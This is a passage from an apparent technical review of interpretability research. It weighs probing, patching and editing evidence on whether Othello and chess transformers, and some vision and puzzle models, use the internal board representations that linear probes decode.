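All the maps so far have been linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if non-linear maps are also allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions, causal abstraction can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, at every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.

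Under these assumptions, the activation identifies the input, so a sufficiently complex map can recover the input and compute the algorithm's variable from it. The variable looks like something the network stored, even though the map computed it. When a swap calls for a different output, the map can select an activation that happens to produce that output. The network then matches the algorithm perfectly even if it has never computed the variable.

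The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that can't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues used the same kind of sentences about two people and a gift, and an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. With flexible nonlinear maps, randomly initialised Pythia models matched the algorithm on 100% of swaps. With linear maps, only the fully trained model came close, and the match improved as the model learned the task.

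The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data. In a simpler task, an algorithm that copies the first input matched only about 50% of swaps with every type of map tested. But untrained models got perfect scores on test examples that weren't used to train the map, so testing on new examples doesn't solve the problem.

Concluding that a model uses the board therefore depends partly on an assumption about how the model could store one. Powerful probes raise the same worry, and testing by intervention instead of prediction doesn't remove it. As with probes, a linear map is the natural choice for a transformer, because the later layers also start from weighted sums. Othello-GPT passes the intervention test with about the simplest map available, one fixed vector for each square and content. That is good evidence that the map isn't doing computation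 credited to the model. It doesn't show that the intervention acts through the path the model normally uses, because the direction $(1,1,0)$ in the toy network is linear too.

### What philosophers require of a representation

Philosophers of cognitive science have long asked when an internal state represents something and when it merely correlates with it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for representation in neural networks. Under these criteria, the activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and an activation must be able, in principle, to misrepresent the property.

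Othello-GPT meets the information criterion, but so would almost any network that receives the moves, because the moves determine the board. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, requires only mutual information greater than zero, which even a random network would have. The other conditions must rule out such networks.

Yetman replaces a single criterion of use with three conditions. The system must be able to exploit the information, doing so must enable robust behaviour related to the property, and the state must play a part in the mechanism that produces that behaviour. Yetman compares a representation to a map of Toronto. If someone could use the map only to soak up spilled milk, it would still carry information about the streets, but its owner couldn't exploit that information. The map also carries information about the ink available at the printer's, but it doesn't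 represent the ink if that information plays no part in anything its owner does.

Othello-GPT can exploit its board representation, because editing the representation changes the model's predictions to fit the new content. Its behaviour is also robust, since almost all its moves are legal even in a quarter of the game tree that was left out of its training. Yetman takes that result as strong evidence that the model is not a look-up table of memorised games. It is weaker evidence that the model uses a board representation, because a collection of local heuristics could generalise in the same way. The condition about the mechanism, which restates the premise about the path, remains the least certain.

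A state that could never be wrong would be hard to distinguish from a mere correlate. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses a difficulty that the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. In the paper's example, a horse in poor light triggers the brain state that dogs usually trigger. This could be an error, or the state could represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and be correct. In Othello-GPT, suppose the activation that normally goes with "c5 is yours" also occurs in a few positions where c5 is "mine". A researcher would need a reason to call those cases mistakes.

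Teleosemantic theories, which Ruth Millikan helped to develop, use a state's function to explain how it can misrepresent. A heart that doesn't pump is failing because its function is to pump. These theories traditionally derive functions from evolution, but *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that functions need not depend on evolution alone. Training is a natural candidate for the source of functions in Othello-GPT. It kept weights that helped the model predict moves, and they presumably helped because the activations matched the real board.

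The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* objects that a genuine representation should be able to be wrong by its own standard, without an outside interpreter, and that by its own standard a language model is just predicting the next tokens well. The objection has some force for an Othello square that affects no legal move, since training would not immediately penalise representing the wrong disc there. It has less force when the error leads the model to predict an illegal move, which is a failure by the standard of training.

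Yetman rejects misrepresentation as a criterion because an inaccurate representation can lead to success and an accurate one to failure. A driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that gets only the highways right, and someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. Even if Yetman is right about the definition, a model's natural errors would be valuable evidence, because they occur without anyone intervening on the model. Othello-GPT predicts a few illegal moves, especially after a pass. If the probe shows a wrong board in those positions, and the illegal move would be legal on that board, the model is probably choosing its moves from the board that the probe finds. If the probe shows the correct board, something else must have produced the mistake.

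### Tests that together would show use

No single experiment establishes all the premises, but a model that passed these tests would leave little room for another explanation:

1. **Decoding.** A linear probe predicts the board on new games much better than a record of who placed each disc.
2. **Swapping.** Copying one square's component from another real game changes the predicted moves as the rules require. Random changes of the same size don't, and the effect is no larger than that of copying the whole activation from a game with the intended board.
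3. **Staying in range.** The effect survives when the researcher confines later units, and as far as possible their combinations, to what occurs in ordinary games.
4. **Removal.** Deleting one square's component harms the moves that depend on that square more than other moves, and more than deleting random directions does. If there are several copies, the researcher has to remove them together.
5. **Tracing the path.** The later units that carry the effect of an edit also respond to the same square in unedited games, and blocking their response changes the predictions there.
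6. **Natural errors.** When the unedited model predicts an illegal move, the decoded board is wrong in a way that would make the move legal.

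## Board information that is present but not used

The smallest Othello models contain a rough representation of the board that seems to have no effect on their moves. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu trained versions of Othello-GPT with one to eight layers and one or eight attention heads on more than 20 million random games. The smallest model, with one layer and one head, predicted a legal move in 94.9% of 29,500 test positions, compared with 99.9% for the best model.

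Linear mine/yours probes also worked on the one-layer models, with accuracy close to the 90.8% they reached after the first layer of the full model. This is low by Othello-GPT's standards. If such a probe recognises every empty square, all its errors fall on discs, so it gets about one disc in six wrong, or six on an average board. It closes about half the gap between the accuracy of Garg's record of who played where and perfect accuracy, while Garg's own probe on the full model closes 92% of it.

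To test whether the models use this board, Hazineh and colleagues edited it at a single layer. After d3, c5, b6, for example, White can play b5 or f3. The researchers would run the model on both continuations, edit the f3 run until the probe's output matched the board after b5, and check whether the scores for the next move now resembled those of the b5 run. They measured this resemblance before and after the edit by cosine similarity, averaged over 50 games. The edit failed to steer the one-layer models' predictions. A model with four layers and one head behaved much like the full model, which has eight layers and eight heads.

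A one-layer model has little chance of passing this test. If the edit comes after the layer, only the final linear map to the move scores remains. Legality depends on combinations of squares. For example, b5 was legal for White because c5 was black and d5 was white. The linear map only adds up evidence from separate squares, which generally isn't enough to work out the new legal moves from an edited board. The layer's feed-forward step might still use a rough board collected by the attention step, but testing that would require an edit between the two steps.

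### Edits that come too late

In the full model, single-layer edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had no visible effect on the next move, although probe accuracy peaked there at 99.5%. Hazineh and colleagues call this surprising. Their explanation is that the model's representation of the board is complete by the middle layers and the model has already used it to choose its moves.

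The attention heads offer some independent support. In layer 6, about 87% of them attend to only one player's moves, which the model presumably needs to do to work out who owns each disc. In layer 7, only 22% do. So the model seems to finish gathering most of the board information just before the edits stop working.

On this reading, the board information in the late layers is left over from an earlier computation that used it, so the failed edits are not evidence against a world model. This is almost unavoidable at layer 8, where only the final linear map remains. Chawla and colleagues similarly explain the one failure of their rotation between two vocabularies. They argue that a change at layer 8 can only relabel the output, because the computation it would have to redirect has already happened. The reading is less secure for layer 7, which still has a whole layer after it.

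Edits in early layers can fail for a different reason, because later layers restore the original board. Single-layer edits can therefore fail in both the early and late layers of a network that relies on its board representation. If they succeed at some layer in between, that is evidence that the network uses the representation. Such edits succeed in the eight-layer model but not in the one-layer models.

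### Endgames, where the moves come first

If Othello-GPT always worked out its moves from the board, the correct board should appear in its activations no later than the correct moves. To test this, Nanda and colleagues found the first layer at which linear probes got all 64 squares right and the first layer at which the model had the correct moves. They read the moves from each layer by applying the model's final linear map to its activation, as if the network ended there, and counted them as correct when the $N$ highest-scoring moves were exactly the $N$ legal ones.

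Early in the game, the board was usually correct at an earlier layer than the legal moves, or at the same layer. From about move 30, the legal moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. In a growing share of late positions, the probes did not find a fully correct board at any layer.

The comparison scores the board more strictly than the moves. A probe that gets each square right 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets the whole board right only $0.99^{64}$, or about 53%, of the time. A single wrong corner square would count as a missing board, even if it affected no legal move. Nanda and colleagues therefore tried two looser standards, one requiring 90% of the squares to be correct and the other requiring only a minimum set of squares that make the legal moves playable. The trend remained under both, so strict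 scoring can't fully explain it.

Legal moves also become easier to find in the second half of the game, when discs outnumber empty squares and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. If every empty square is legal, a model can list the legal moves perfectly by knowing only which squares are empty. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simple features like this, perhaps combined with whether a square is surrounded by the player's discs or lies on the border, could replace the full board late in the game.

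Even so, adding board directions still works after move 30, with an average error of only 0.112. Nanda and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The model may contain several circuits for finding legal moves, only one of which uses the board, or it may make a rough prediction in its early layers and then refine it using the board. Their other measurements fit the second hypothesis. When they applied the final linear map after different layers, the top move was illegal 21.5% of the time after the first layer, 4.9% after the fifth and 0.1% after the eighth. But these averages cover whole games, and several circuits that finish at different layers would produce the same gradual improvement.

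Hazineh and colleagues found that their single-layer edits had less effect late in the game, and they suggest that the model may then rely only on surface statistics. Nanda and colleagues edited every layer and got low error in endgames. These results are compatible if the model has several routes to the answer. An edit at one layer leaves the other routes intact, and they still favour the moves of the real game, but editing every layer could outweigh them. The low error therefore shows that the board representation can still control the output in an endgame, but it overstates how much the representation contributes when nobody intervenes.

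Board probes become less accurate late in the game. Nanda and colleagues leave open whether the model stops tracking the board because shortcuts are good enough, or learns shortcuts because tracking has become too difficult. Cao and colleagues found that illegal moves become more common late in the game, which suggests that the shortcuts don't fully compensate for the less accurate board representation.

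### Properties that a task can't use

Knowing the board is useful in Othello, but Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, studied properties that could not help with the task. They trained small language networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To make tense useless, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They made similar training sets in which all the subjects, or all the objects, were singular, and trained comparison networks on equal amounts of ordinary data. Then they probed all the networks for each property on new sentences in which it varied.

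The table gives probe accuracy in percent for one of the four designs, a recurrent network that averages its activations over the words of a sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Trained on ordinary data | Trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

For the other three designs, holding the property constant never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points. Much of the information the first probes found came from the word vectors, which had already been trained on other text for a different task. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, the same design, trained on the full ordinary data, fell from 82.5% to 61.4% accuracy on tense.

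Othello-GPT starts from random weights, so it can't have inherited its board information in this way. But a second experiment found useless information in networks without any such inheritance. The inputs were pairs of strings made of the letters a and b, and the network had to classify whether both strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c at a random place in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe detected its presence well above chance. Networks with smaller activations did the task equally well and kept less of this irrelevant information.

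They conclude that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success. But a failure can also mislead when the researcher has chosen the wrong labels, as happened with the black/white probes on Othello-GPT.

### Counting shapes in an image

*Linear Latent World Models* gives an example of an activation that is readable but has no influence. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found the opposite as well, activations that have influence but are not readable, in a vision transformer that counts shapes. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps a running vector, or token, for each. An extra classification token collects information from the patches, and the model uses this token to make its prediction. Huang and Chang fine-tuned a 12-layer model on simple images with one to ten black shapes until it counted them perfectly.

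They then copied activations between pairs of images. In one pair, the first image had a square and a rectangle, and the second had only the same square. Because the square was identical in both, copying its token from the first image into the second should have left the answer at one, but in the middle layers it changed the answer to two. The square's token must have carried some information about the rest of the image, although linear probes on such tokens recovered the total count only poorly.

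| Activation | Can a linear probe read the count? | Does copying it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Shape tokens, middle layers | poorly | yes |
| Shape tokens, final layers | yes, above 90% | no |
| Classification token, middle layers | yes, about 90% | no |
| Classification token, final layers | yes | yes |

The cases where a probe can read information but changing it does not affect the output resemble those in Othello. By the final layers, it is too late for information in the shape tokens to reach the classification token. In the middle layers, the classification token already contains a good estimate of the count, but the patches are still adding to it and can undo a change. Huang and Chang propose roughly this explanation and call it preliminary.

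The tokens that influence the answer but are hard for probes to read are more difficult to interpret. In another test, the original image had three shapes and the altered one had only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's token from the original changed the answer to two, never to three. This fits the probes' low accuracy, because a token with an incomplete count would move the answer in the right direction without fixing it. However, the probes had only 750 training images for ten possible counts, and each activation has 768 numbers, so a probe might miss information that the later layers can use. Huang and Chang tested patching on 20 pairs of images and report the same pattern across them.

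### Deleting what the probe reads

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) deleted readable information instead of replacing it. They studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states, a slow "high-level" one and a fast "low-level" one. On Sudoku, linear probes on the high-level state could detect whether a cell's digit also appeared elsewhere in its row. Their accuracy rose from 74.1% at the first of 16 steps to 88.3% at the last, so the network wasn't just carrying this information over from the input.

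If $\hat{w}$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the deletion is

$$z \leftarrow z - (z^{\top}\hat{w})\,\hat{w}.$$

Deleting the probe's direction from the network's high-level state barely changed its answers, about as little as deleting random directions did. Setting the whole state to zero at every step lowered the share of correct cells from 81.8% to 62.5%. So the answers depend heavily on the state, but the probe's direction appears to matter no more than a random one.

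The deletion is too small to show that the network does not use information about repeated digits. Probes for the same property, trained from different random starts, had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.71. Deleting one of two such directions leaves the other with $\sqrt{1-0.71^2}$, or about 70%, of its length, so the network may still have ample access to the property. Repeated deletion, as in amnesic probing, would be a stronger test. The random control has a related weakness. When almost any single direction can be deleted without harm, equal results are weak evidence about which directions the network uses.

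Rodrigues and Kang also tried sparse autoencoders. Deleting the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku performance by 3.6 points, and deleting 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4. They take the similar drops as a sign that the computation is spread across the state, though activity may be a bad way to rank features by importance.

Their maze results make a stronger case against judging how much a state influences the output by how well probes can read it. Probes detected whether the network had found a valid path with 95.7% accuracy from the high-level state and 92.1% from the low-level one. From the fourth step on, replacing the low-level state with one from another maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points, while replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last step. But setting the high-level state to zero throughout lowered the share by 32.5 points, compared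 with 8.5 for the low-level state, and neither result could have been predicted from the probes' accuracy.

Language models can also contain information that a probe finds but the model barely uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that removing features used by both a probe and the model changed the model's answers far more than removing features used only by the probe. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports that, in a model trained on board games, shifting a middle layer's activations along a direction for whose turn it was did not change the model's move, but copying in a late layer's activation from another board changed the move in 66 of 100 cases.

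### Why unused information persists

A transformer keeps old information by default because its layers add to the residual stream. Take a direction $d$ that encodes part of the board after layer $l$, and let $o^k$ be everything that layer $k$ adds. After the last layer $L$, the component along $d$ is

$$d \cdot x^L = d \cdot x^l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} d \cdot o^k.$$

The component along $d$ remains through the last layer unless later layers cancel it. To cancel it, a layer would have to compute the same quantity again and subtract it.

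Training does little to remove information the network doesn't use. It changes the weights to lower the prediction loss, and a component that doesn't affect the output doesn't affect the loss either. The pressure to remove unused information comes mostly from its interference with other information that needs the same directions, which would explain why the smaller networks of Ravichander and colleagues kept less noise. Othello-GPT may lose some board information in the same way, since the original nonlinear probes did worse at the last layer than at the one before.

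The model is unlikely to erase the board completely, because Nikolaou and colleagues proved that activations almost surely preserve the input. But their proof also covers random networks, so it can't explain why a linear probe reads the board so easily in late layers. The probe can do this because the residual stream carries forward a board that earlier layers have already represented linearly.

Some information may also look unused because the researcher has tested only one prediction. The layer 7 activation at move 20 contributes to the prediction of move 21, but attention in layer 8 can also use it when the model predicts move 22 or move 40. Editing that activation could therefore change later predictions even if the prediction of move 21 stays the same, and a researcher who checks only move 21 would miss the effect.

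## Chess models: evidence for and against use of the board

Researchers disagree about whether chess models use the board that a probe finds when they choose moves. Some have edited that board and seen the moves change to match. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, conclude that in most of their models the board has no causal role. Chess is harder to track than Othello because each side has six kinds of piece, a move is illegal if it leaves the player's own king under attack, and some moves depend on the history of the game. For example, a player can't castle once the king has moved.

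### Testing for a board through moves alone

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, tested for board tracking without examining activations. They wrote each move as two tokens, the square a piece leaves and the square it goes to, so a researcher can give the model a game plus the first half of a move and see how it completes it. Suppose the game begins e2e4, e7e5, g1f3, b8c6 and the next token is f1. The piece on f1 is a bishop, though the notation doesn't name it, and White's first move opened its diagonal, so the legal completions are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. If the next token is f3 instead, the legal completions are the knight's moves: d4, e5, g1, g5 and h4.

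With enough training games, the models completed such moves legally with high accuracy. Davis and colleagues report an overall legal-move rate of 97.7%. Accuracy dropped when the model could not attend to the whole game.

A model that had only learned which pairs of squares often occur together would do badly on this test, because the right completions depend on which piece is moving and what blocks its path. But each query concerns one piece, so a collection of local heuristics could also pass. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) trains networks on 10 million games to output the exact position of the entire board. Success on that task shows that a network can track the board when trained to do so, but not that a network trained only to predict moves does.

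### A model trained on human games

Edits had worked well on the Othello model trained on synthetic games but poorly on the one trained on human games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that the set of human games was too small, and trained two networks on 16 million online chess games. The networks process standard chess notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3") one character at a time. This notation names the piece but usually not the square it comes from, so the network has to infer which knight can reach f3.

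The 8-layer network made legal moves 99.6% of the time and scored 46% against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, counting draws as half a win. The 16-layer network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64%. All 100 sampled games diverged from the training data within ten moves by each player.

Karvonen trained linear probes to classify the contents of each square into 13 categories, with separate probes for White's and Black's turns. Another probe classified White's skill as a rating below 1550 or above 2050. The table gives the best accuracy in percent.

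| Network | Board, trained | Board, random weights | Skill, trained | Skill, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 99.1 | 75.0 | 88.6 | 70.2 |
| 16 layers | 99.6 | 74.7 | 90.5 | 69.3 |

Skill is a different kind of hidden variable from the board, because the rules and the moves don't determine it. Strong and weak players choose different moves, so knowing a player's skill helps predict their moves.

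Karvonen edited the board by finding a piece that the network was about to move and subtracting the probe direction for that piece on its square, at several layers. The network then produced five moves in each of 5,000 such positions, and the table shows the percentage that were legal.

| Network | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8 | 41.0 |
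| 8 layers, edited | 81.8 | 90.4 |
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4 | 92.0 |

The edits led both networks to make moves that were legal only on the altered board, in addition to suppressing moves of the removed piece. In the edited 16-layer network, the share of moves legal on the altered board was 6.6 percentage points higher than the share legal on the real board, so at least 6.6% of its moves were legal only on the altered board, for instance because another piece could move to the vacated square. For the 8-layer network, the minimum was 8.6%. Without an edit, at most 0.2% of either network's moves could have been legal only on the altered board.

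Davis and colleagues give an example of a larger edit. After e2e4, d7d5, their model gave 75.8% of its probability to White capturing the pawn on d5. They edited four squares so that Black's advanced pawn stood on e5 instead, where it blocks White's pawn on e4. The model then gave almost no probability to moving the e4 pawn and 76% to moving the pawn on d2.

Karvonen's edits also had side effects, such as making the probe less certain about other pawns. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* gives another reason for caution. It reports that another chess transformer has a direction for pins, in which a piece can't move without exposing its king. Changing activations along that direction altered the model's evaluation of positions, but a placebo direction for a broader concept, the alignment of a king with an attacking piece, had a larger effect, even though the two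 directions were nearly perpendicular. Subtracting the direction for the same kind of piece on a different square would be a stricter control than the random vectors Davis and colleagues used.

Karvonen edited the network's representation of player skill by adding to its activations the difference between the average activations in 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones. From the normal starting position, this raised the 16-layer network's score against Stockfish only from 69.6% to 72.3%. After 20 random opening moves, it raised the score from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen's explanation is that random openings make the network predict weak players' moves, and the skill probe did classify 99.4% of such games as low-skill. Subtracting the vector lowered the score from the normal position to 11.9%, but this is weaker evidence because far more disturbances would make a network play worse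 than better.

### An opponent that provokes illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity tested whether a model ever breaks the rules, not how often it does so in typical games. They call a model sound if its most probable move is legal after every legal sequence of moves. To look for counterexamples, they had an adversary play White against the model. The adversary makes only legal moves and wins if the model replies with an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game is over.

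The strongest adversary looks one reply ahead. Let $W(s)$ be the set of legal moves after the game $s$, and $M(b \mid s,a)$ the probability that the model gives to reply $b$ after White plays $a$. The adversary chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in W(s)} \; \max_{b \notin W(s,a)} M(b \mid s,a),$$

the legal move after which some illegal reply has the highest probability.

The study trained 24 transformers, each with 12 layers, activations of 768 numbers and 86 million parameters. It used six collections of games. Three contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games. The other three were curated and contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by Stockfish and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. For each collection, one model learned to predict the next token and another learned to spread its probability evenly over all legal tokens. Two more models had the same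 objectives but were trained jointly with a board probe.

On ordinary test games, the models trained on the larger collections (8 million games or more) made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. The strongest adversary succeeded against every model trained on random games at least 97% of the time, and against most of the others nearly 100% of the time. The main exceptions were next-token models trained on many curated games. Against the one trained on Lichess games, the adversary succeeded about 39% of the time when play began from the opening of a training game, but 86.4% of the time after 30 random moves by each player. Models can score well on ordinary tests and still fail against the adversary because the tests average over typical games, while the adversary searches for unusual ones.

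Not every success shows that the model failed to learn a rule. The training games had at most 150 moves, counting each player's turn as one, and many models suddenly failed beyond that length. Balogh and Jelasity take this as evidence that the models don't use an abstract board, which would work at any length. But these networks use a separate learned vector for each place in the input, and training never adjusts the vectors for places it doesn't reach, so the models could fail there whether or not they use a board. Some models with a different architecture, LLaMA, continued to make legal moves past the limit.

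The attacks prove that the models are unsound, but they don't show whether the models use a board, since a network could track every piece correctly and still misapply a rule. Balogh and Jelasity address that question with four arguments about their linear probes.

### Attacking the probe's board

One of the adversaries chooses the legal move that maximises the board probe's error. The paper argues that if the model chose its moves from the probed board, corrupting that board should produce illegal moves. The attack did make the probe much less accurate, but in many cases it beat the model in a smaller share of games than random play did. The table shows the results, in percent of games, for the next-token model trained on 10 million random games.

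| How White chooses moves | Total success | Illegal move | False game ending | Average moves played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 67.3 | 9.3 | 16.4 | 106.5 |
| The model's most probable move | 17.2 | 6.0 | 9.2 | 46.7 |
| The model's least probable move | 51.6 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 96.7 |
| To maximise the probe's error | 54.1 | 13.4 | 38.2 | 43.9 |
| To provoke an illegal reply | 97.2 | 44.5 | 50.2 | 51.5 |

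The breakdown weakens the argument. Random play has a higher total than the attack on the probe, but its games last more than twice as long. Illegal moves and false endings account for only 25.7 points of its 67.3%, and the rest presumably came after move 150. The attack on the probe produced more of both than random play did, in far fewer moves. It also produced more illegal moves than random play in 11 of the 12 models trained on random games.

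The argument is stronger for the Lichess next-token model, against which the attack succeeded only about 6% of the time, compared with 10.7% for random play. But even here, the attack maximises the error over all 64 squares, while the model's reply depends on only a few of them, so a large error elsewhere need not make the reply illegal. A fairer test would attack the squares that determine whether the model's most probable move is legal.

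### Gradients and joint training

Balogh and Jelasity also compared two gradients at the last layer: the direction of change in the activation that most increases the probe's error, and the direction that most increases the move predictor's error. The gradients' average cosine similarity was between 0.000 and 0.034 in all 24 models. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the board and the moves occupy independent parts of the activation.

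Two random vectors of 768 numbers have an average cosine similarity of zero, with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{768}} \approx 0.036.$$

The gradients are about as close to perpendicular as unrelated directions would be, but two directions can also be perpendicular when activity along one causes activity along the other. For example, a middle layer might represent "black pawn on e5" along a direction $p$, and a later layer might read $p$ and write along a perpendicular direction $q$, which raises the score for capturing on e5. The move would then depend entirely on the board, yet the gradients for the board and the move could be perpendicular at the last layer.

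The gradients also reflect the model's errors, not only what the activation represents. A next-token model's error depends on which legal move the player chose, which the board doesn't determine. The models trained to predict all legal moves avoid this problem, but not the problem with $p$ and $q$.

The third argument is that training a board probe jointly with the network barely makes its moves more reliable. For next-token models trained on 10 million random games, joint training raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5% to essentially 100%. With joint training, the strongest adversary still provoked illegal moves in 45.2% of games, compared with 44.5% without it. This is good evidence that an accurate board in the last layer doesn't prevent illegal moves.

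A board in the last layer would be of little use to the network, because only the final linear map follows that layer, and attention at later positions reads the outputs of earlier layers. Joint training could have improved the board in earlier layers too, since its training signal passes back through the whole network, but nothing required an accurate board to appear early enough to guide the move. Toshniwal and colleagues instead added the names of pieces to some of the moves in the training data, where every layer could use them, and found that this board information helped models trained on few games.

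### Moves that are illegal on both boards

The remaining argument concerns the model's own mistakes. If an illegal move came from a mistaken board, it should be legal on that board. The table gives the percentage of illegal moves provoked by the attack on the probe for which this was true. (The paper's text describes the figures the other way round, as moves illegal on both boards, but only the caption's description fits the argument.)

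| Training games | Next token | All legal tokens | Next token, joint probe | All legal tokens, joint probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 38.6 | 47.7 | 36.5 | 46.0 |
| Random, 2 million | 27.9 | 32.8 | 10.7 | 25.9 |
| Random, 10 million | 14.4 | 10.5 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| High-quality, 500,000 | 30.5 | 51.4 | 25.8 | 57.5 |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 18.1 | 12.4 | 3.4 | 18.4 |
| Lichess, 16 million | 19.3 | 9.3 | 2.3 | 14.2 |

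Errors in the probed board could explain a quarter to more than half of the illegal moves made by the models trained on 500,000 games, but less than a fifth of those made by the models trained on the three largest collections. This is the most direct of the four arguments because the models made these illegal moves without any change to their activations.

A model that had the correct board but misapplied the rules would also make moves that are illegal on both boards, so such moves don't show that the model doesn't use its board. Balogh and Jelasity's classification of the errors makes misapplied rules a serious possibility. Only attempts to move a nonexistent piece or an opponent's piece clearly indicate a mistaken board. In every model, the most common errors included choosing a piece that could not move, or breaking a more complicated rule such as the ban on moving a king next to the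 opposing king. Balogh and Jelasity acknowledge that these errors can come from either a wrong board or a poor grasp of the rules.

The percentages also lack a baseline. Some illegal moves would be legal on a mistaken board by coincidence, and without an estimate of how many, it is hard to tell whether 19.3% is high.

### The wrong layer to look for use

All four arguments depend on probes of the last layer, and Karvonen's results show how misleading that layer can be. The table gives the percentage of moves that were legal on the altered board after an edit at a single layer of the 8-layer network. With no edit, the figure was 41.0%.

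| Layer edited | Legal on the altered board |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 |
| 4 | 73.4 |
| 5 | 85.5 |
| 6 | 77.2 |
| 7 | 56.8 |
| 8 | 42.5 |

An edit to the board at layer 5 changes most of the moves and works almost as well as an edit at several layers. An edit at layer 8, the last layer, does almost nothing, as in Othello, so someone who tested only that layer would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the board. The board can still be readable at the last layer. In Davis and colleagues' network, probes were 94% accurate there, one percentage point below their peak.

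Balogh and Jelasity's probes may not have found the best representation of the board either. Their probe for the Lichess next-token model was 97.0% accurate, or about two wrong squares per board, while Karvonen's best probe made about one error in every four boards. The networks differ, but Karvonen also chose the best layer and trained separate probes for each player's turns, while Balogh and Jelasity used one set of black/white labels for both players' turns.

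The network that Davis and colleagues edited has the same depth and width as Balogh and Jelasity's and splits moves into the same tokens, so the Lichess models probably also respond to edits in their middle layers. It is less clear whether models trained on random games do, because they have no strategy to learn and make different kinds of errors.

### An experiment on the same models

Balogh and Jelasity have released their networks and probes as *chess-models*, so other researchers could settle much of the dispute by testing the middle layers. They would train probes at every layer, then replace the component of the network's activations that represents one square with the same component from another real game, and check whether the predicted moves change as the rules require. Replacing the component for an unrelated square should not change the moves in this way.

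The decisive part would use the positions just before the adversary provokes an illegal move. In some of them, a middle-layer probe may show a mistaken board on which that move would be legal. The researchers would correct the mistaken squares and let the model continue. If the illegal move disappears, and equally large changes to other squares don't remove it, the mistaken board probably caused the error.

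If accurate middle-layer probes exist but neither kind of edit works at any layer, Balogh and Jelasity's conclusion would be much stronger. A mixed result is also possible, in which edits control the moves in ordinary games but the illegal moves occur mostly on boards that the middle-layer probes decode correctly. The model would then be using the board but applying the rules to it unreliably.

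## How the board is computed: general rules or many local ones

For Othello-GPT, researchers have traced parts of the computation itself, in addition to testing whether the board affects the moves. The computation has two halves: from the list of moves to the board, and from the board to the legal next moves. A programmer would write a short general rule for each half. Much of what researchers have found in the network looks more like a large collection of separate checks, each tied to a few squares, and they disagree about what follows from that. (Layers here run from 1 to 8. Several of the studies count from 0, so their layer 5 is the sixth.)

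### Attention heads that follow one player

Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier moves to the current position. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* sorts the heads of the eight-layer model by the moves they attend to. "Mine" heads attend to moves by the player about to move, and "yours" heads to moves by the opponent. "First" heads attend only to the first move of the game, and "latest" heads to one of the last two moves. The table gives the percentage of each type in each layer.

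| Layer | Mine | Yours | First | Latest | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 0 | 0 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 62.3 | 25.0 | 0 | 12.5 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 49.9 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 0 | 12.6 |
| 7 | 10.2 | 11.5 | 28.8 | 0 | 49.5 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 26.5 | 25.8 | 23.4 | 24.2 |

At least 87% of the attention heads in layers 3 to 6 follow one player's moves. Across these layers, the error of the linear board probes falls from 2.9% to 0.5%. These heads attend to the whole list of moves in the early layers and only to the most recent moves in later layers. This would fit a process in which the early layers collect the record of the game and the later ones correct for recent changes, but attention patterns show only which positions a head attends to, not what information it takes from them.

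### How the model finds the empty squares

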